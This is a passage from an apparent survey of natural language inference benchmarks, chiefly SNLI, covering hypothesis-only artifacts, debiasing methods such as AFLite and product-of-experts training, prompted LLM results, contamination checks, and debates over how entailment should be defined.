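| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points, and the smaller training set explains only about 4 of them. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that models are less capable than their benchmark scores had suggested. But AFLite deletes any pair whose label is easy to predict from RoBERTa's representation of both sentences, and the label would also be easy to predict if RoBERTa had understood the pair. For example, AFLite deleted the valid inference from a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand to the hypothesis "A man smiles." The researchers acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy pairs.

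The filter also keeps pairs with doubtful labels. One has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", and is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. Human accuracy fell by 10 points, so some of the models' loss comes from harder or more debatable pairs. A filter built on RoBERTa's own representations also favors pairs that are hard for RoBERTa in particular, much as ANLI's writers looked for examples that their target models got wrong. When the filter used representations from the much weaker ESIM, RoBERTa lost 13.7 points instead of 30.

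The filtered data are more informative when used for training. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a less heavily filtered set of 182,000 pairs and tested it on HANS. Most other studies have used HANS only with models trained on MultiNLI.

| SNLI training data | Non-entailed, overlap (%) | Non-entailed, subsequence (%) | Non-entailed, constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
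| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. The filtered model, trained on a third of the data, relied less on the overlap heuristics than the model trained on all of it, but it still accepted more than half of the false hypotheses in two of the three groups. The two models scored within 2 points of each other on the stress tests.

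### Deleting pairs can reverse a clue

Changing the training data while keeping the test set the same is a fairer way to test whether a model needs a shortcut. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) deleted every training pair that a hypothesis-only BERT labelled correctly and trained a new BERT on the rest. The new model scored 71.2 percent on the ordinary SNLI test set, compared with 90.8 percent for a BERT trained on the full training set.

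The 20-point drop does not show that hypothesis clues had supplied 20 points of the score. The smaller training set could explain a small part of it. The hypothesis-only model was right on 61.8 percent of test pairs, so if it did about as well in training, some 210,000 pairs remained. In the AFLite study, BERT lost less than 4 points when trained on fewer than half that many randomly chosen pairs. The larger problem is that deletion reverses clues, as it can in the Hard subset. Once the contradictions that the hypothesis-only model predicts are gone, "nobody" becomes a clue for the other labels.

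He and colleagues also repeated the deletion with a classifier that uses the words of both sentences but not their order. ESIM, trained on the remaining pairs, scored 22.2 percent on the ordinary test set. A network that had simply learned too little would score about 33 percent, so ESIM must have learned rules that were wrong for most test pairs.

### Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training keeps all the pairs but gives the main model little reason to learn the clue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a biased model, which can use only the shortcut. For SNLI's wording clues this would be a hypothesis-only model. They then train the main model on full pairs, and multiply the two models' probabilities for each label before calculating the error:

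p̂(c) = p(c) × b(c) / Σₖ p(k) b(k).

Here p(c) is the main model's probability for label c, b(c) is the biased model's, and the sum runs over the three labels. Training adjusts only the main model at this stage, and the researchers use p alone at test time.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. An untrained main model gives each label a third, so the combined probability of contradiction is already 0.9. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p̂(correct label), where p̂ is the combined probability. If the correct label is contradiction, this quantity is 0.1, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the correct label is entailment, it is 0.95, and the main model has to learn to use the premise.

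The formula is exact only if the clue and the rest of the pair are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by adding two tokens to MultiNLI, one that usually indicated the correct label and another that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to favor labels other than the one the clue indicated. It assigned an average probability of 22.5 percent to the label indicated by the unreliable token, compared with the 33 percent it would have assigned if it had ignored the token.

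### Results on SNLI and HANS

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the biased model and the main model at the same time and tested the main one on SNLI. They also tried a second method, debiased focal loss, which multiplies each pair's training error by (1 − b)², where b is the biased model's probability for the correct label. The Easy column below is calculated from the other two columns and does not appear in their paper. The calculation uses the fact that the Hard subset, which contains the pairs a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, makes up 33 percent of the test set.

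| Model | Training | Full test set (%) | Hard (%) | Easy, implied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 | 95.5 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1 | 82.2 | 94.0 |
| BERT | Focal loss | 89.6 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| InferSent | Focal loss | 73.5 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

BERT lost at most one point of accuracy. He et al., who arrived at the same formula independently, also found a loss of 1.0 point, from 90.8 to 89.8 percent, with the same kind of clue that had led to a 20-point loss when they deleted pairs. InferSent, an older recurrent network, lost up to 11 points. BERT evidently has other ways to reach about 90 percent, whereas InferSent's 84 percent depended heavily on the hypothesis. Part of InferSent's loss may also come from having less to learn from, since both methods reduce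 what a model learns from the easy pairs, and a network without BERT's pretraining needs more data.

The retrained BERT models still did 10 to 12 points better on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. Ignatev and colleagues found about the same gap for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so a real difference in difficulty probably explains much of it.

The results so far concern clues in the hypothesis. He and colleagues also used, as the biased model, the classifier that takes the words of both sentences as input. BERT's accuracy then fell to 84.7 percent, and ESIM's fell from 88.0 to 62.3 percent. They don't attribute the whole loss to shortcuts, because the words of two sentences narrow down what the sentences can mean, and a model trained to avoid that information loses some of the meaning too.

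For HANS, researchers trained on MultiNLI and gave the biased model measures of word overlap. Clark and colleagues raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4 to 67.9 percent, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Giving less weight to pairs that the biased model already labeled correctly with confidence did slightly better, at 69.2 percent. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 66.3 percent with a product of experts and 69.3 percent with focal loss. With a hypothesis-only biased model instead, HANS accuracy did not improve, which suggests that removing one shortcut can leave another in place. He and colleagues, however, found large HANS gains even with a hypothesis-only biased model. HANS scores vary so much between training runs that the disagreement may be due to chance.

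Removing hypothesis clues also improves transfer only slightly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested SNLI-trained BERT on other datasets, and product-of-experts training raised its accuracy on SICK only from 57.1 to 57.3 percent. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on SciTail, even though they tuned the strength of the method separately for each dataset.

### A 2026 study of agreement with a biased model

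Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on all of SNLI. Accuracy was 89.3 percent with ordinary training and 89.1 percent with product-of-experts training, a difference of about 20 test pairs that could easily be chance. ELECTRA-small gave the same label as a model that sees only the hypothesis 49.85 percent of the time after ordinary training and 45.00 percent after product-of-experts training.

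Despite the title, the method weights training pairs instead of multiplying predictions. Each pair's weight is about 1/m^1.5, where m is the highest probability the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, right or wrong. Pairs on which that model is confidently wrong therefore count for less, even though they best teach a model not to rely on clues in the hypothesis.

Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right, so the agreement figures should be compared with the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7 percent in the text and 45.8 percent in the table of results. The 57.7 percent figure is inconsistent with the reported agreement of 45.00 percent. A model with 89.1 percent accuracy is wrong on 10.9 percent of pairs, so it would have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 57.7 − 10.9 = 46.8 percent.

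With 45.8 percent, a model whose errors were unrelated to the hypothesis-only model's answers would agree with it about 44 percent of the time. The ordinary model agreed about 6 points more often than that and the retrained one about 1 point more, so on this reading retraining removed most of the excess agreement with almost no loss of accuracy.

The lower agreement is evidence that the retrained model's errors follow this particular set of clues less closely, but not that the model is better at inference. Agreement also falls when a model makes different errors or, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, becomes biased against the label the clue suggests. Agreement also doesn't measure reliance on clues that the hypothesis-only model missed. That model's accuracy was only 45.8 percent, compared with 67 percent for fastText, so it missed many clues that fastText had picked up.

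### Training on machine-written counterfactuals

Another method adds pairs in which the clue points to the wrong label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) searched SNLI for two-word phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is", which appeared 1,784 times, always in pairs labelled contradiction. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, then rewrote the premises of 14,631 pairs containing such phrases so that a different label became correct. In one pair, boys jump on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside." Adding "inside" to the premise changed the correct label from entailment to contradiction. Two language models checked each rewrite, and both had to approve it.

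Román Jaimes continued training an ELECTRA-small model on these pairs and their originals, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with a different set of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data. Consistency in the table again means that the model labeled both the original and the rewritten version correctly.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI (%) | Original and rewritten pairs (%) | Consistency (%) |
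|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Rewritten pairs and their originals | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, mixed with ordinary SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The first model scored 89.4 percent and the last 88.4, but their consistency scores differ by 17.5 points. A hypothesis-only model scores zero on consistency because both versions of each example have the same hypothesis.

Some of the gain may be specific to the test, which has only 468 originals and their rewrites, all from the same process as the training data. None of the rewritten premises is labelled neutral, so a model that recognised GPT-5-mini's style could rule out that label. The checking models also had to assume that anything the premise leaves out is absent from the scene. SNLI gives an example in which the hypothesis has two men laughing at cats that the premise never mentions. SNLI labels it neutral, but under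 that rule it would be a contradiction. This difference may partly explain the point of accuracy lost on ordinary pairs. Román Jaimes did not test the model on human-written revisions like those of Kaushik and colleagues, which would have been a more independent test.

### Whether any single word should predict the label

All these methods require deciding which patterns count as shortcuts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict rule that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. With three labels, each should have a probability of one third whichever word appears. They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

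Human writers almost inevitably break this rule. Suppose a word should be equally common under two labels, but writers discard a fraction r of the sentences that use it under the second. The first label's share then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), and collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it down. Gardner and colleagues test each SNLI word with

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that have a given label. To allow for 28,000 words, z has to be about 5 before a deviation counts. A word with 1,000 occurrences then needs a share of about 41 percent, and one with 100,000 needs only 34 percent. Many ordinary words fail, including "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment.

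Models also learn these weak patterns. When an ALBERT model trained on SNLI received only one word as input, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in whole sentences.

Some of these correlations are true of language and the world, which is an obvious objection to removing them. Gardner and colleagues partly agree. They accept that using "amazing" is sensible when sorting real film reviews, and that some near-certain patterns in grammar aren't artifacts. In SNLI, someone who knows that the premises are photo captions, mostly about people, has good reason to expect "Nobody is sitting" to be false. Training a model to ignore that could make it worse at understanding captions.

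The objection is a good reason not to call every such correlation spurious, but a much weaker reason to reject the rule as a way to design tests. If "nobody" predicts the label, we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model read the premise, even if the prediction is sensible. The rule isn't sufficient either, because a pair of words, such as "running" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis, can still predict the label.

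The SNLI score can't show how much a model depends on correlations, whichever ones one accepts as legitimate. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiment, three versions of BERT scored within a point of one another on the full test set. The version with ordinary training scored highest on that set but lowest on the Hard pairs. Two models at 90 percent may therefore have reached their answers in noticeably different ways.

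## Large language models not fine-tuned on SNLI

BERT kept its score when researchers removed most of the benefit of hypothesis clues, but it had still learned the task from SNLI's training pairs. Large language models can attempt SNLI without that training. They receive an instruction and the two sentences, either with no labelled examples (zero-shot testing) or with a few (few-shot testing). A model tested this way has had little opportunity to learn SNLI's same-picture rule or the link between "nobody" and contradiction, unless its pretraining text included the dataset. A high score is therefore better evidence of general inference ability than the same score from a fine-tuned model, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may simply apply the labels differently.

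### Llama and Mistral models on five benchmarks

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from Mistral. The benchmarks were the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. The prompt listed the labels as lettered choices, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

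Without examples, all six models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. One example made them much more accurate, and accuracy levelled off at around ten examples. The best models then reached 80 to 90 percent on some benchmarks, but none exceeded 70 percent on ANLI. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, except on αNLI, where the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models both scored about 86 percent.

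The jump in accuracy from zero examples to one suggests that the zero-shot scores greatly understate what these models can do, since a single labelled pair can show a model what kind of answer the prompt calls for but can't teach it much about inference. Very small models may have less inference ability before fine-tuning. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* scored 34.3 percent on SNLI before fine-tuning, which is about chance, and about 90 percent afterwards.

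Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model improved fairly steadily on SNLI, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between training time and accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. The far smaller BERT passes 90 percent on SNLI after fine-tuning, so a prompted model seems to need many more parameters and much more pretraining to approach that score.

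### Whether the benchmark leaked into pretraining

Madaan and colleagues checked the two models they had trained themselves for contamination, meaning test data in the pretraining text. For each test pair, they calculated the share of its tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the pretraining text. They subtracted accuracy on the pairs with little overlap from accuracy on the whole benchmark. If the models had memorised answers, the difference should be positive.

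The gain from overlap with the pretraining text was close to zero. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with that text, but the researchers suspect this is because the premises come from public sources. ANLI showed an apparent gain at the strictest threshold, which they attribute to the very small number of pairs left without overlap.

This is good evidence against one kind of leak, but it is limited. The smaller model was at chance on SNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect, and the SNLI result depends on the 70-billion-parameter model alone. The released Llama and Mistral models had different pretraining data. The method also works poorly on SNLI because most entailed hypotheses have at most seven words and punctuation marks combined, so an eight-token match will usually fall in the premise, which doesn't reveal the label.

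The check also covered only test pairs. A model whose pretraining data included SNLI's 550,000 labelled training pairs could have learned the same-picture rule and the wording clues without seeing the test set. Srikanth and Rudinger say the models in their study may have seen NLI data in pretraining. The scores of prompted models are therefore only partly independent of SNLI's conventions.

### Forty errors and the disputed pairs

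Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had labelled incorrectly, to check whether the errors were real, and found some ambiguity in every pair. In one pair, a speaker says that annexing Cuba is possible but that "they" wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. In another pair, most people chose the model's answer and only a minority chose the gold label.

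This supports the view that many remaining errors on MultiNLI are matters of interpretation. But even if the 40 errors were a random sample, up to about 7 percent of all the model's errors could still be clear mistakes. The researchers do not describe how they chose the 40, and the examples they print come from the disputed pairs in ChaosNLI. If all 40 came from those pairs, they were almost certain to be ambiguous.

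ChaosNLI's disputed SNLI pairs are more informative because each has its original label and a new majority label from 100 people. The last three rows come from the original ChaosNLI study.

| Model | Match with original gold label (%) | Match with new majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1 | 64.3 |
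| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Always the most common label | 44.7 | 53.7 |

Llama 3.1 405B has more than a thousand times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, yet it matched the original labels 10.3 points less often. The gap grew slightly, to 11.4 points, when a different crowd supplied the labels, which suggests that RoBERTa's advantage doesn't come only from the quirks of SNLI's annotators. Fine-tuning apparently taught RoBERTa something about how people in general label such pairs, for instance how likely a statement must be before most of them say that it follows. It isn't clear that knowing this amounts to inference ability.

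Madaan and colleagues also compared the probability each model gave each of the three labels with the share of people who chose that label. Larger models came closer to the human shares than smaller ones did, but no model came nearly as close as one group of people came to another.

### How much the prompt matters

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, November 2026) tested small, open, instruction-tuned models on MultiNLI and two other datasets, but not on SNLI. The models had to answer in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The prompts included between zero and 15 examples, with ten different random selections.

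| Model | Parameters | Best MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Examples in the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 80.9 | 15 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 80.7 | 15 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 72.2 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68.9 | 1, labelled entailment |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 50.4 | 1, labelled entailment |

These are each model's best results over all the prompts, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Even so, all five models scored below a fine-tuned BERT-base, which reached about 84 percent.

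Phi-4-mini's result shows how little a single prompt can reveal. With one example, it gave nearly every MultiNLI pair the same label, and it remained unreliable up to five examples. With 15, it almost matched Gemma 2, a model more than twice its size. The label of a lone example could matter as much as the number of examples. Dikaios and colleagues measured how far a model's mix of labels was from the true mix with

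TVD = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|,

where qᵢ is the share of answers with label i and pᵢ is its true share. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.67 on MultiNLI, whose labels are equally common. Llama 3.2 scored 0.28 after an example of entailment and 0.61 after a neutral one, so in the latter case it had almost stopped distinguishing between pairs.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports similar failures on an artificial inference task when the prompts contained no examples. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly all of 42,000 prompts the same label, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the task. Yet on MultiNLI, also without examples, Gemma 2 used the three labels in nearly the right proportions, with a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.014. Failure under one prompt evidently doesn't show that a model lacks the ability under others.

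### Statements that are already familiar

Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B accept a hypothesis because it is familiar, whatever the premise. The prompts included four worked examples. The test pairs were short statements about named people, places and things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas."

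Each model was first asked whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. The verb phrase in the premise was then replaced with a random one, producing, for example, "George Bush resided in Texas." The hypothesis no longer follows, although it is still true. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3 percent of the hypotheses it had called true and for 18.8 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A few of these answers were right, because a manual check found that 9.6 percent of the random premises entailed their hypotheses by accident.

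Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The two rates fell to 39.0 and 17.6 percent, a ratio of 2.2. GPT-3.5 also recognised fewer true entailments when other well-known names replaced the originals, as in a sentence about Helsinki exporting apples, even though the inferences were still valid. The share it recognised fell from 92.3 to 55.3 percent.

McKenna and colleagues also found that, with names masked, all three models accepted false entailments 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis used a more common verb phrase than the premise. This bias often leads to the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific verb such as "sprint" entails a general one such as "run". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports the same pattern in NLI datasets, so fine-tuning on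 them may strengthen the bias.

SNLI is a poor test of the familiarity bias because its captions describe anonymous people, and a model cannot have learned in pretraining whether "the man" in a caption is asleep. A model could score high on SNLI and still misread a contract because it relies on what such contracts usually contain. The frequency bias, however, would probably help on SNLI, where entailed hypotheses often replace a word like "dog" with a more general one like "animal".

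It is only partly clear whether the familiarity bias persists in current models. GPT-4 also did substantially worse when the correct label went against the bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) narrows the problem to cases where the premise is unfamiliar. More recent studies measure a related bias with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. One invalid syllogism with a true conclusion is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers."

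In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They define belief bias as accuracy where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy where they conflict. It ranged from 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B to −13.7 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma and one other model did better where logic and plausibility conflicted. The bias was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.4) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B (0.8).

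The large positive bias values are misleading, because most of the conclusions count as unbelievable and many are nonsense. The published counts imply that a system rejecting every conclusion would get 78 percent right where logic and plausibility agree and 26 percent where they conflict. It would therefore show a bias of 52 points even though belief had no influence on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 percent of valid conclusions. If it had done so regardless of their content, its bias would still have been about 43 points. The small values are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.6 percent right even when plausibility conflicted with logic, so the best models of 2025 showed almost no bias on simple syllogisms.

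Researchers still treat the question as open. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an international competition that scores models by dividing their accuracy by a penalty, which grows with how much believability affects a model's answers. Syllogisms state their premises explicitly and briefly, so they don't show how a model performs when it has to find the relevant sentence in a long document.

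### GPT-4o's SNLI score and later models' reasoning

A search for SNLI, ANLI or HANS scores from the leading models of 2026 found none. The most recent SNLI scores it found for commercial models are 88.5 percent for GPT-4o and 89.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, both from Srikanth and Rudinger's study of atomic statements. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, scores 3.2 to 4.6 points higher than GPT-4o in other studies. With a sample of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1 point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

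Later models do extremely well on some tests of pure deduction. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, Elamparithy et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In one problem, Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly, so Batman is friendly. The problems took up to 11 steps. A second version replaced the adjectives with random strings of characters so that models could not use the adjectives' meanings.

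| Model | Training on the task | Ordinary words (%) | Random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 64 | 65 |
| Flan-T5-base | 40,000 problems | 76 | 54 |
| BERT-base | 40,000 problems | 71 | 61 |

GPT-5 made no errors on 3,600 problems of each kind. The SNLI scores are strikingly lower, but they come from different models, and these results don't rule out that GPT-5 would score 93 percent on SNLI. GPT-4.1, which is much closer to GPT-4o than GPT-5 is, did worse than a fine-tuned BERT on the deduction problems with ordinary words, just as GPT-4o does worse than RoBERTa on SNLI. In both cases, a small model trained on thousands of examples of one format beat a much larger model that had no such training. With random strings, however, GPT-4.1 scored 4 points higher than BERT. Even with ordinary words, the fine-tuned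 models' average accuracy fell from about 90 percent on the shortest chains to 50 percent, or chance, on the longest.

Some current models also make mistakes in deduction. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five recent models, mostly the cheaper versions in their families, on problems with the labels true, false and uncertain. When asked for a label alone, the models averaged 80.0 percent on FOLIO, a set written by experts, and 65.4 percent on the hard part of ProverQA, where problems need six to nine steps. The models often derived useful intermediate facts but stopped too early and answered "uncertain".

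### Why GPT-4o might trail RoBERTa

Label conventions are a likely cause, because typical prompts name the three labels without saying that both sentences describe the same picture. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, for example, tells GPT-4o-mini only that it is an inference classifier and should output one of three words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) asks the model whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that takes "contradict" literally would answer neutral on pairs such as the race car and the lonely road. Srikanth and Rudinger's 12 examples included four contradictions, which may have conveyed some of the rule but probably not all. An experiment could measure this effect directly by stating the rule in the prompt.

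Random label errors can't explain the gap, because they lower every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Disputed labels could, because a fine-tuned model can learn which label annotators usually choose in such cases. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 405B trailed RoBERTa-large by 10.3 points. Those pairs make up about 15 percent of the SNLI development set, so they would add about 1.6 points to a gap on the whole set. If GPT-4o's errors follow a similar pattern, more than half of its gap of about 4 points comes from pairs where at least four of the five annotators agreed. The same-picture rule can still account for some of that portion, because annotators who all know the rule will agree.

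GPT-4o's 88.5 percent accuracy is also close to that of the individual annotators whose votes decided the gold labels. Their own labels match the gold label 89.0 percent of the time. A score below RoBERTa's is therefore compatible with ordinary human competence at the task.

Changing the prompt can easily move a score by more than 4 points. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, asking for some reasoning before the label raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 67.0 to 76.9 percent on FOLIO but lowered Grok 4.3's from 71.9 to 63.8 percent on ProverQA. Ignatev and colleagues' study of inference from pictures also tested GPT-4o on ordinary SNLI text, with a different prompt and sample. Weighting GPT-4o's scores on the Easy and Hard pairs by each group's share of the test set gives 92.8 percent, about a point below fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored higher on the Easy pairs and GPT-4o on the Hard ones.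 The difference on the Hard pairs could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if part of RoBERTa's lead came from clues in the hypotheses.

Some of the errors may still be failures of everyday inference. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) used ConceptNet to look up how words in the premise and hypothesis are related, then gave these relations to language models. For the premise about a dog holding a ball, a model might be told that a dog is an animal and distinct from a cat. Accuracy rose by more than 10 percent for some models, mainly on pairs without entailment. This suggests that those models either lacked the relations or did not use them, although a more structured prompt could also help in other ways.

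Success at deduction doesn't rule out such gaps. Roy and colleagues' problems state every rule needed for the answer, whereas SNLI problems state none, not even that a person asleep can't be hiking or that a saxophone isn't a guitar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* concludes that language models still fall well short of people on inferences that depend on word meaning and knowledge of the world. Its evidence, which includes a score of 51.77 for the 2023 model Llama 2 when given three examples, is too old to settle the question for models three years newer.

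### What SNLI can rank

SNLI can still distinguish between models trained or prompted in the same way. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, larger Llama models scored higher than smaller ones, as they do on most other tasks. SNLI is also useful for tracking a large model's progress during training, though it is less useful for a small model.

The ranking is much less reliable between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. RoBERTa-large was trained on half a million labeled SNLI examples, while GPT-4o was given a dozen, plus any that leaked into its pretraining data. The gap between them was 3 to 5 points in one study and about 1 point in another, with different samples and prompts, which is too unstable to show which model draws better inferences.

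A fairer comparison would use the same test pairs for every model, explain the same-picture rule in the prompt, vary the examples and score the answers against labels from new crowd workers. If RoBERTa-large still outscored current frontier models, that would be a reason to think it judges captions better, but weak evidence about other kinds of inference, given how often RoBERTa accepts false conclusions in HANS.

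## Conceptual arguments about inference and saturated benchmarks

Better prompts and new annotators would make SNLI scores easier to compare but would not settle which labels are correct. Designers of inference tests disagreed about that from the start, and some of the dispute over the 90 percent scores comes from that disagreement.

### Strict and loose definitions of entailment

Logicians and linguists usually define entailment strictly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) explains two strict definitions. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference holds whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. Semantic entailment depends on the ordinary meanings of the words, and requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible world where the premise is true. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not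 overweight" in this sense.

Neither definition covers everything readers infer. "Some students passed the exam" suggests some failed, but it would still be true if everyone had passed. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature.

The strict definitions also count too many inferences as entailments. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that a self-contradictory premise is true in no possible world, so it strictly implies every hypothesis. The premise that Oswego both is and isn't New York's capital would then entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. A set of mathematical axioms would also entail theorems that no ordinary reader could derive from them.

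Dagan, Glickman and Magnini wanted a definition of entailment useful for search engines and question-answering systems. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they count a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically judge that it can be inferred from the text. Their guidelines accept inferences that are very probable but not certain. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis that he died in 1993 is labelled true, although he could have been wounded in the shooting and died the next year. The later standard wording, in NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), is that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

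Korman and colleagues find counterexamples to that wording too. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it extremely likely that John lost, but he could have won, so they don't count "John lost the raffle" as entailed. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" does entail that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, though hardly any reader would think of it. They propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it, whether or not the reader actually would.

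SNLI's instructions asked workers for a caption that was "definitely true", which is stricter than "most likely true", but left them to decide what counted as definite. The pair about a woman wearing headphones resembles the raffle example. A narrow majority of the original annotators accepted that she was listening to music, but nearly all the later ones chose neutral. The two groups could have agreed on how likely she was to be listening to music and still disagreed about whether that was likely enough for entailment.

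### Linguists' categories and ordinary readers

In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) criticised the first PASCAL dataset for mixing different kinds of inference. They distinguished entailments from conventional implicatures, which particular words or constructions carry, and from conversational implicatures, such as the inference from "some" to "not all". A further category, general world knowledge, is harder to define. They argued that some PASCAL pairs fit none of these categories, and proposed adding pairs that test known patterns of inference.

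Manning (2006), as quoted by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, replied that the standard should be what a person "would be happy to infer from a piece of text". Manning wanted the judges to be awake, careful and moderately well informed, and to use their usual background knowledge, but not to be semanticists. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* (2006) that marking out the kinds of inference does not mean excluding world knowledge from the task.

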